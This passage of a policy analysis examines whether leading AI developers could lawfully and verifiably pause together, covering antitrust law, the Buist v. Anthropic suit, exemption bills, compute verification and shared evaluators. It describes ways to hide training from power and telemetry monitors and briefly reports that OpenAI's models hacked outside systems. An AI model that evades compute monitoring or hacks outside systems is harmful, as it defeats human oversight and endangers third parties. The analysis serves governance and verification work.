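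Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts have long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. To win, a plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

A court can infer an agreement from what companies do, and the agreement need not be written, signed or secret. But similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a claim that regional phone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for staying out. Plaintiffs therefore look for further evidence, such as conduct that would have hurt a company unless its rivals did the same.

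This rule helps developers that lose their inability arguments together. If four companies pause in the same month but only one has lost its argument, a court may suspect a deal, because the other three gave up sales for no obvious reason. If all four have lost it, each has its own reason to stop. But the companies' staff and leaders have weakened this defence by signing "Pacing the Frontier", which describes intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". A plaintiff could cite that as evidence that no company would have paused without assurances from the others.

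Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court chooses a standard for judging it. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, which means the court does not ask whether they did any harm or why the companies made them. For most other agreements, the court applies the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with a milder restriction.

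The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private customers can sue as well. Private suits matter most for a pause, because even an administration that supports the pause cannot promise that no customer will sue.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The obvious defence of a joint pause, that it would save lives, is similar to an argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. It added that exceptions to the Sherman Act for potentially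 dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Companies that think competition is too dangerous in their industry therefore have to persuade Congress to change the law.

Under this ruling, a court weighs competitive harms against competitive benefits, and many of the benefits of a pause are not competitive. If a pause prevented a biological attack, most of the people it saved would be bystanders, not customers who got a better product. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, quotes one who thinks the 1978 ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from trading off competition against safety at all. The expert also fears that allowing this once would invite companies to offer many other social goals as excuses.

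Developers could argue that safety is a competitive benefit. Businesses may buy more AI if they trust it, and a shared test could help them compare products. This argument is a reasonable defence of common testing but a much weaker defence of a pause, because customers would get nothing new until the pause ended.

Agreements to restrain technology can be challenged under competition law even when they don't involve prices. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies had set up a joint research programme and shared their patents, which looked like cooperation in the public interest. The government alleged that they had used this arrangement to ensure that none of them installed the equipment before the others. The defendants settled that year without admitting wrongdoing,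 so no court ruled on the claim.

The carmakers allegedly delayed a protection, whereas AI developers who paused together would be delaying the hazard. Prosecutors might consider that difference when deciding whether to sue, but a court following the 1978 ruling would have little freedom to do so. The carmakers' case also points to a risk in common safety standards, since companies that agree on a minimum can easily come to an understanding that none of them will exceed it.

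In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, which had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the inquiry early the next year without bringing a case, but the companies still had to respond to it.

### From pausing alone to agreeing on a delay

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies section 1 of the Sherman Act to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because a company that truly decides alone has not made an agreement. A pausing agreement carries considerable risk, because the companies would be contracting to cut research, development and supply. That looks like a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily treat as automatically illegal.

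The mutual auditor, which Alaga and Schuett preferred for the time being, is harder to classify. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the auditor and none with its rivals. But each would promise to pause when another developer's model failed, so one company's failure would restrict the others' output. Courts have found conspiracies among rivals who dealt only through a common partner, so separate contracts would not rule out a conspiracy here.

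Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could give the companies an arguable case for the rule of reason. Courts have applied that rule where rivals must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. The analogy is strained, because AI companies have sold competing models for years without a joint pause. They would have to argue that no *safe* product could exist without one, which is close to the engineers' argument.

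Legally required pausing, the last version, does not violate antitrust law, since the companies would be obeying an order.

OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead considers the commitment to stop competing unilateral and probably lawful. Assisting the rival would presumably need its consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

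Most cooperation on safety is much less drastic. The table compares four things that developers might do.

| Act | Agreement between rivals? | Likely legal treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | No | Outside section 1 | Seeking assurances that rivals will follow |
| Companies share safety findings | Yes, to exchange information | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
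| Companies adopt a common safety standard | Usually | Rule of reason | Excluding a rival, or forbidding members to do better |
| Companies agree to delay models | Yes | Probably illegal automatically | Fixed dates and penalties for leaving |

Even a company acting alone should be careful how it invites others to join. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts, under a statute other than the Sherman Act. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival.

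Companies already share some safety findings. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have an arrangement for exchanging information. Felstead expects most work of this kind to survive a legal challenge. The legal risk grows when companies give each other access to unreleased models, because a rival could work out what will be released and when.

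Companies have sometimes used common standards to keep out competing products. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, which they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability.

Standards are also harder to defend when all developers lose their safety arguments at once. Suppose four companies agree not to release any model that fails a certain security test. The rule is an ordinary quality standard if three of them can pass, but if none can, it stops every release, and a plaintiff can call it an agreement to restrict output. The companies would have a stronger defense if they had adopted the standard before anyone knew who would fail, and if each could resume releases as soon as its own model passed.

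### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A court may soon have to decide some of these questions. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that they make a single claim, under section 1, that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

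The plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis later that day as the acceptance. As Stan points out, the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. Every factual source is an executive's public statement or a press report.

The plaintiffs also allege that the companies had been working together in private. They point to a working group that they say had met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

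The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own accountability with collective restraint, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks that leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies would itself be dangerous.

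The public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than they first appear. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which endorses an opinion but doesn't promise any action. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, but that alone doesn't slow anything down. The companies had not agreed on what would trigger a pause, how long it would last or when work could restart. This was the main criticism of their plan as a safety measure, but it helps them in court, because a plaintiff will struggle to prove an agreement that has no terms. Lehane's confirmation could do the companies more harm if documents show that the joint work covered release dates or training plans.

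The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Their subscription prices did not rise, so they argue that a slowdown gives them less improvement for the same monthly fee, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. They concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop, but they say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives and that a court can stop a continuing injury.

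If subscribers did prove a loss, the damages could be large. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a year's slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber has lost $12, and the class has lost $240 million. Tripling that gives $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

The case is still at an early stage. By 3 October, according to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. No judge had approved a class or tested any of the allegations. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

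### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies. He thought the government did not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

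These positions are closer than they sound. Altman was talking about public confidence in safety, and OpenAI can let in evaluators without consulting a rival. Amodei wanted protection for talks between rivals, including talks about pace. The plaintiffs in *Buist* still cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead regardless. If a court accepts this reasoning, companies will learn that it is unwise to ask publicly whether their plans are legal.

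Officials have reacted coldly. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The same report describes the exemption companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, although Amodei had called for a narrow one.

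In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, which would include a joint pause.

The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than reducing the risk was insubstantial. The attorney general could seek a court order against an agreement that failed this test or was likely to increase AI risks overall. The notices would stay secret, so the public might never learn what the companies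 had agreed to stop.

The bill fits a shared loss of inability arguments well because it defines a risk as the *potential* for AI to help substantially with a biological or cyber weapon, to escape its operators' control, or to improve itself in a way that makes such harms more likely. A developer that could not rule out one of these capabilities would not have to prove that its model had it.

The sponsors presented the bill differently. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) is mostly about Chinese espionage and does not mention pausing. It states that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and market allocation, but in the bill's text that prohibition applies only to the part on sharing information. A company that hid a market-sharing deal inside a joint delay would probably still fail the purpose test, but Congress could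 easily close the gap.

A similar House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was more cautious. It covered exchanging information to coordinate a delay but did not mention making agreements. Companies would have had to notify the FTC too, and would have lost their protection if either agency found their conduct unreasonably anticompetitive.

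Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The separate Senate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Hawley is a member, and its House companion, *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026), went to the House Judiciary Committee. Neither bill would protect the companies in *Buist*, because they protect only delays that companies report in advance.

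Most experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would help companies predict what the agencies will do, but it would not stop subscribers from suing.

### Routes that already exist

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they carry out a plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, so it could still sue later. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. It might be better for them to start with a modest request, such as a plan for sharing test results, since an administration that talks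 about companies building barriers to competition is unlikely to approve a pause.

In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These would have helped little anyway, because their safe zone covered joint research only if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. A project that included all the leading developers would leave few serious rivals.

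The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research stronger protection. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a winning plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, which would be $240 million instead of $720 million in the earlier example. Developers could probably use the act to design and run safety tests together. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners market or supply, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

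The same act protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them. It would give some protection to a body that wrote a test for dangerous capabilities, but none to developers that used the body's meetings to agree on release dates.

Joint lobbying is much safer than a private agreement to pause. Since a 1961 case in which railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, the Supreme Court has let competitors petition the government together, even for a law that restricts competition. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, but they cannot start one by private agreement while Congress decides.

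The Defense Production Act comes closest to the waiver that Amodei wants, and it needs no new legislation. Section 708 lets the president consult an industry and approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow such an agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A pause to secure models that can attack power grids might qualify. But the government has to sponsor the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve its purpose. Felstead mentions the section only as a subject for future work, although it may be the strongest existing route for an administration that wanted a pause.

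### The European rule

A pause that satisfied American law could still break European law, because all the leading developers sell in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. As in the American case of 1969, the companies had held back a technology without fixing a price.

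Unlike section 1, Article 101 contains an exemption. An agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. It restricts competition no more than it has to.
4. It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

European law leaves more room for a safety argument than the 1978 American ruling does. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on environmental and social agreements allow benefits to society to count if the people who benefit include most of the customers in the affected market. Developers could argue that their subscribers would be as exposed to an engineered pandemic as anyone else.

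The third condition would be harder to satisfy, since the companies would have to explain why separate pauses or regulation would not be enough. The fourth would be easier to meet with a short pause in training than a long one, because the companies could keep competing on price and service with their existing models. Joint research is also automatically exempt, but only for competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, and the exemption does not generally allow them to limit output.

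Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. If they judge wrongly, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, which would be $5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

### How much the law blocks and how much fear does

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement in which the leading developers bind one another to delay their models. In the United States, such an agreement would probably be illegal even if the danger were real and the companies sincere. The companies would have a better legal argument in Europe, but it might still fail. An act of Congress or a government-sponsored agreement could remove the American obstacle, but neither looks likely under an administration that opposes the idea.

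Fear of antitrust law explains more of the hesitation when the cooperation is milder than a pause. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers could work together on safety standards. Yet developers have since tested each other's models and, by Lehane's account, worked together for weeks without a waiver. Legal risk may have limited this cooperation but did not prevent it. Companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk, says Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the Senate bill.

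Antitrust is an even poorer explanation for a company's failure to pause by itself, since section 1 does not apply to a decision it makes alone. Several developers could each publish a rule for when they will stop, based only on their own models and safeguards. If they all lost their safety arguments in the same month, they would all stop without having agreed to. The rules could not require that the others stop too, which is the condition that makes a joint promise attractive. A company that paused this way would have no contract to enforce against a rival that carried on, and would have to judge from the outside whether the others had stopped.

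## Whether rivals could trust and check a joint pause

How well a company can tell whether its rivals have paused depends on what they promised to stop. Anyone can see when a new model goes on sale. A large training run occupies thousands of chips and draws a lot of power, so inspectors have something to look for. A company's internal use of its own models is almost invisible from outside. A company also has to learn of cheating soon enough to respond. It needs this information about every serious rival, because pausing may make sense only if it is fairly sure that all of them will pause too.

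### Release

Rivals can check a pause on releases without any new institution, because they can see what a company sells and buy access to it. They could still miss an upgrade released under an existing model's name, or a stronger model that the company supplies privately to a few customers. Regular tests of each product would probably reveal the upgrade, but private supply would be harder to spot, especially if the customer was a government agency.

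### Training

The simplest check on training is compute reporting, in which a developer or its cloud provider declares how much computing each run uses. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union still requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These reports go to officials, so rivals would not normally see them. A lot of training can also go unreported. A company could train for four weeks on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, without crossing the old American threshold.

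Power use could reveal AI training even if a company reports nothing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose measuring it with a meter that the data centre's operator does not control. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Answering users' requests normally doesn't produce this pattern. In simulations where nobody tried to hide the training, their detector found it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

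They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Randomly varying the amount of work in each step was the most effective, hiding training in 73% of the recordings. The detector still caught 87% of such runs over a full day, and in a small test the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model.

These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had pointed out in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for this kind of detection, and simulated rates only partly fill that gap. Other work with a regular cycle could set off the detector, and a company could flatten the rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge at every step. The method also assumes that the chips are synchronised, which some kinds of training do not require.

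Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Suppose a company declares 100 units of work, each of which could use between 1 and 1.5 joules, depending on the chip's settings and the precision of its arithmetic. Inspectors have to accept any reading up to 150 joules. If the company does the declared work with 100 joules, it can use the other 50 to run 100 hidden units at half a joule each.

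*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how much hidden work power readings could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is a cautious upper limit. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. A schedule designed to match an honest reading could still hide at least 41%. With the tightest extra restrictions, which include letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the upper limit fell to about 6%.

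In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from sensors inside the chips, such as temperature, power and memory use, to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An operator could also falsify the readings, and Kimpson and colleagues write in their paper on covert compute that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to prevent this does not yet exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence of what its chips did, but this would not cover chips the company had never declared.

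Most proposals for verifying international AI agreements rely partly on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that seven included on-site inspectors, five included compute reporting, and five included whistleblower protection. Inspectors could start work before most of the new verification hardware is ready, but a company would have to let them in.

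### Internal use

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and a rival would have had little chance of noticing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. Measuring power use is little help because staff using a model for research create much the same load as customers using it.

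In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what protections are in place and who is responsible. Developers could include some of this in the private reports that rules in California, New York and the European Union call for. Regulators would then know more, but rivals would still have to take the company's word.

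Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could check a pause much better, because they could read records of experiments, see which models staff were using and question researchers. They could then tell rivals whether the company was keeping its promise without revealing how its models work. They might still miss a small team working on separately rented chips, and the company could steer them away from projects it wanted to hide.

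Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access in September 2026. For a pause, the evaluators would also need permission to warn rivals of a breach within days, and the rivals would have to accept the evaluators as independent.

Staff who disapprove of a secret project can reveal what evaluators miss. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. It might not protect those who report that their company broke a private promise to a rival, unless the company had written the promise into its published safety framework, which the law requires it to follow. Leaks can also come late, so a rival that relied on them might discover cheating only after the pause had ended. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed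 aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### A six-week halt

Suppose companies A, B and C agree to train no new models for six weeks but to keep selling and using their existing ones. Each was about to start a 100-day training run. B postpones its run but has its researchers work on other ways to improve.

| What B does during the halt | What a power meter would show | What an embedded evaluator could see | Does it break the promise? |
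|---|---|---|---|
| Runs small experiments to find a better training method | Perhaps a faint rhythm, hard to tell from permitted work | The experiments and their results | Only if the halt covers small runs |
| Gives an existing model more reinforcement learning | A load that partly resembles ordinary use, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts | New versions of the model | Only if the halt covers further training of old models |
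| Uses its best model to write code and training data for the next one | Ordinary use | The work, though its purpose may be unclear | No |
| Builds better tools around an existing model | Ordinary use | Higher scores with the same weights | No |

If the small experiments make training 25% more efficient, B's next run will take 80 days instead of 100, so B will finish 20 days before A and C. If all three companies do the same, none gains a lead, but the six-week halt delays their next models by only 22 days.

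An evaluator could test B's best system at the start and end of the halt. A jump in its scores would reveal extra training or better tools, but the tests would not reveal a new training method that B was saving for later. The companies could also ban the experiments used to develop such methods, as Alaga and Schuett's scheme would by holding back related research. But safety researchers also need to train small models, and an experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Someone would have to decide which experiments to allow, and B's rivals would have good reason to want a say in those decisions.

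### The planned standards body

Shared inspectors would be easier to arrange if the companies had an organisation to appoint them. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published in July 2026, proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded, federally supervised body that polices US brokers. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily share their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

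Hassabis wanted the body to test models and to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. But a review shortly before release would reveal little about how a company had been using the model internally. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

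Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the effort on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

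Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to Li Jia in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

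The provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. Li reports that the working group was still debating whether the body should test models itself, since the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation may lack the resources to do enough testing. Certified auditors and prompt incident reports would be useful during a pause, but the reported plans do not include the power to coordinate a slowdown that Hassabis had suggested.

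Nobody has set out how the authority would enforce its rules. US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, which can bar a broker from the industry, but an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and carry on as before. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, so the founders would still have to guess what Meta was doing.

On 29 September, the three companies joined Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing a White House accord that calls for an outside auditor at each frontier developer and regular meetings on safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Each auditor would report to a committee of the developer's own board, so rivals would not necessarily learn what the auditor found. Basu reports that Trump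 called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start".

### Why these companies distrust one another

No set of checks would cover everything, so the companies would have to trust each other on some points. Their financial interests make that difficult. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A rival could reasonably wonder whether a call for restraint was also meant to impress investors or protect a lead. OpenAI, which had put off its own listing, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Both companies need investors to believe that they will remain among the leading developers.

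A stock market listing could also make a company's promise to pause more credible. If a listed company announced a halt and secretly kept training, shareholders could sue it for misleading them.

The companies also compete for staff. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI. A company that pauses may worry that bored researchers will leave for a rival that hasn't paused. But when researchers move between companies, secretly breaking a pause also becomes riskier, because anyone who leaves the secret project can tell their next employer about it.

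A dispute over credit shows how easily the companies can disagree about even a short, informal wait. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind announced a similar result two days later, and Hassabis said it had held back because the organisers had asked AI companies to wait. An OpenAI researcher replied that an organiser had asked the company to wait only until the closing ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Each side could believe it had behaved properly because there were no shared written terms to check. A joint pause would need such terms, and someone to settle disputes about what they meant.

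Past policy changes give rivals another reason to doubt a joint pause. Anthropic dropped its unconditional duty to pause in February 2026, and in July the Future of Life Institute recommended that it reverse a change made in that revision. The institute also judged that companies' safety frameworks generally have "weak teeth", and that some lack numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. A company that can rewrite its policy alone could also back out of a promise to its rivals, so a pause would be more believable if companies had to give public notice some weeks before leaving it.

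### China and open-weight models

Checking Chinese developers would be even harder. Chinese companies have not promised to admit American evaluators, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Hassabis's testing body could test Chinese models that developers wanted to offer in the United States, but not those they kept in China. Some outside checking would matter all the more because American companies that fear losing their lead to China will want early warning of any cheating.

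Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has identified data centres housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

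Satellites can reliably find data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If China's chips use about as much power as H100s, they would fit into 112 sites of that size, although training one model across so many sites would be very difficult. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that an agreement could track new chips, but that finding hidden older ones will become impractical as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

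*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Export authorities do not yet use the method but could try it on chips sold abroad before a treaty depended on it. The method would show that a chip had moved, but not what it was computing.

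Open-weight models are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download and test them. But thousands of users could continue improving their own copies while the original developer kept its promise to pause. Further training often takes far less computing than building the model did, so it could fall below a reporting threshold and take place in an ordinary office building, undetected by satellites or inspectors. Models outside the pause could therefore catch up even if every participating company complied.

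## Shared evaluators and the risk that all capability claims fail together

A joint pause would rely on a small number of outside evaluators, several of which already test models from more than one developer. Sharing evaluators makes results easier to compare, but one mistake could make several companies' safety arguments wrong at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, four backup generators in one basement protect a power station less than they seem to, because a single flood can stop all four.

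### Who tests whom

METR has the widest reach. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, while SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

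The table combines METR's work with examples from developers' system cards and announcements since 2025.

| Evaluator or test | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous work and loss of control | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, agents inside Google and Meta |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro |
| SecureBio | Help with biological weapons | ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's models |
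| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | ChatGPT agent, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | ChatGPT agent, Claude Opus 4 |
| Cybench (public test) | Hacking challenges | Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory questions | Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 |

Developers still do most of the testing themselves, so an error at METR or Apollo would not automatically undermine a developer's claim. But developers often use the same tests as everyone else. People outside the companies also rely heavily on METR's chart of how quickly AI is improving. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that publications covering AI cite the chart regularly.

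### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose four developers each claim that their model lacks a dangerous capability, and each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all four claims are wrong is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that half of each claim's error comes from one shared cause, such as a test that misses the dangerous skill. This cause occurs in 5% of cases and makes all four claims wrong. All four could also be wrong for separate reasons, but that adds less than one case in 100,000. So all four are wrong in about one case in 20, which is 500 times as often as before.

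Someone who examined only one company would not notice the difference, because each claim still has a 10% chance of being wrong. The shared cause lowers the chance that at least one of the four claims is wrong from about 34% to about 23%. But if one claim turns out to be false, the chance that the other three are false too is about 50% with the shared cause, compared with one in 1,000 if the errors are independent.

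Nobody has measured how much error real developers' claims share, but even a small amount matters. If a tenth of each claim's error is shared, all four claims fail together in about 1 in 100 cases.

Errors in safety assessments can also carry over from one model to the next. In July 2026 Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If the assessment of Fable 5 was wrong, the comparison provides less reassurance about Opus 5.

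### Tests that have become too easy

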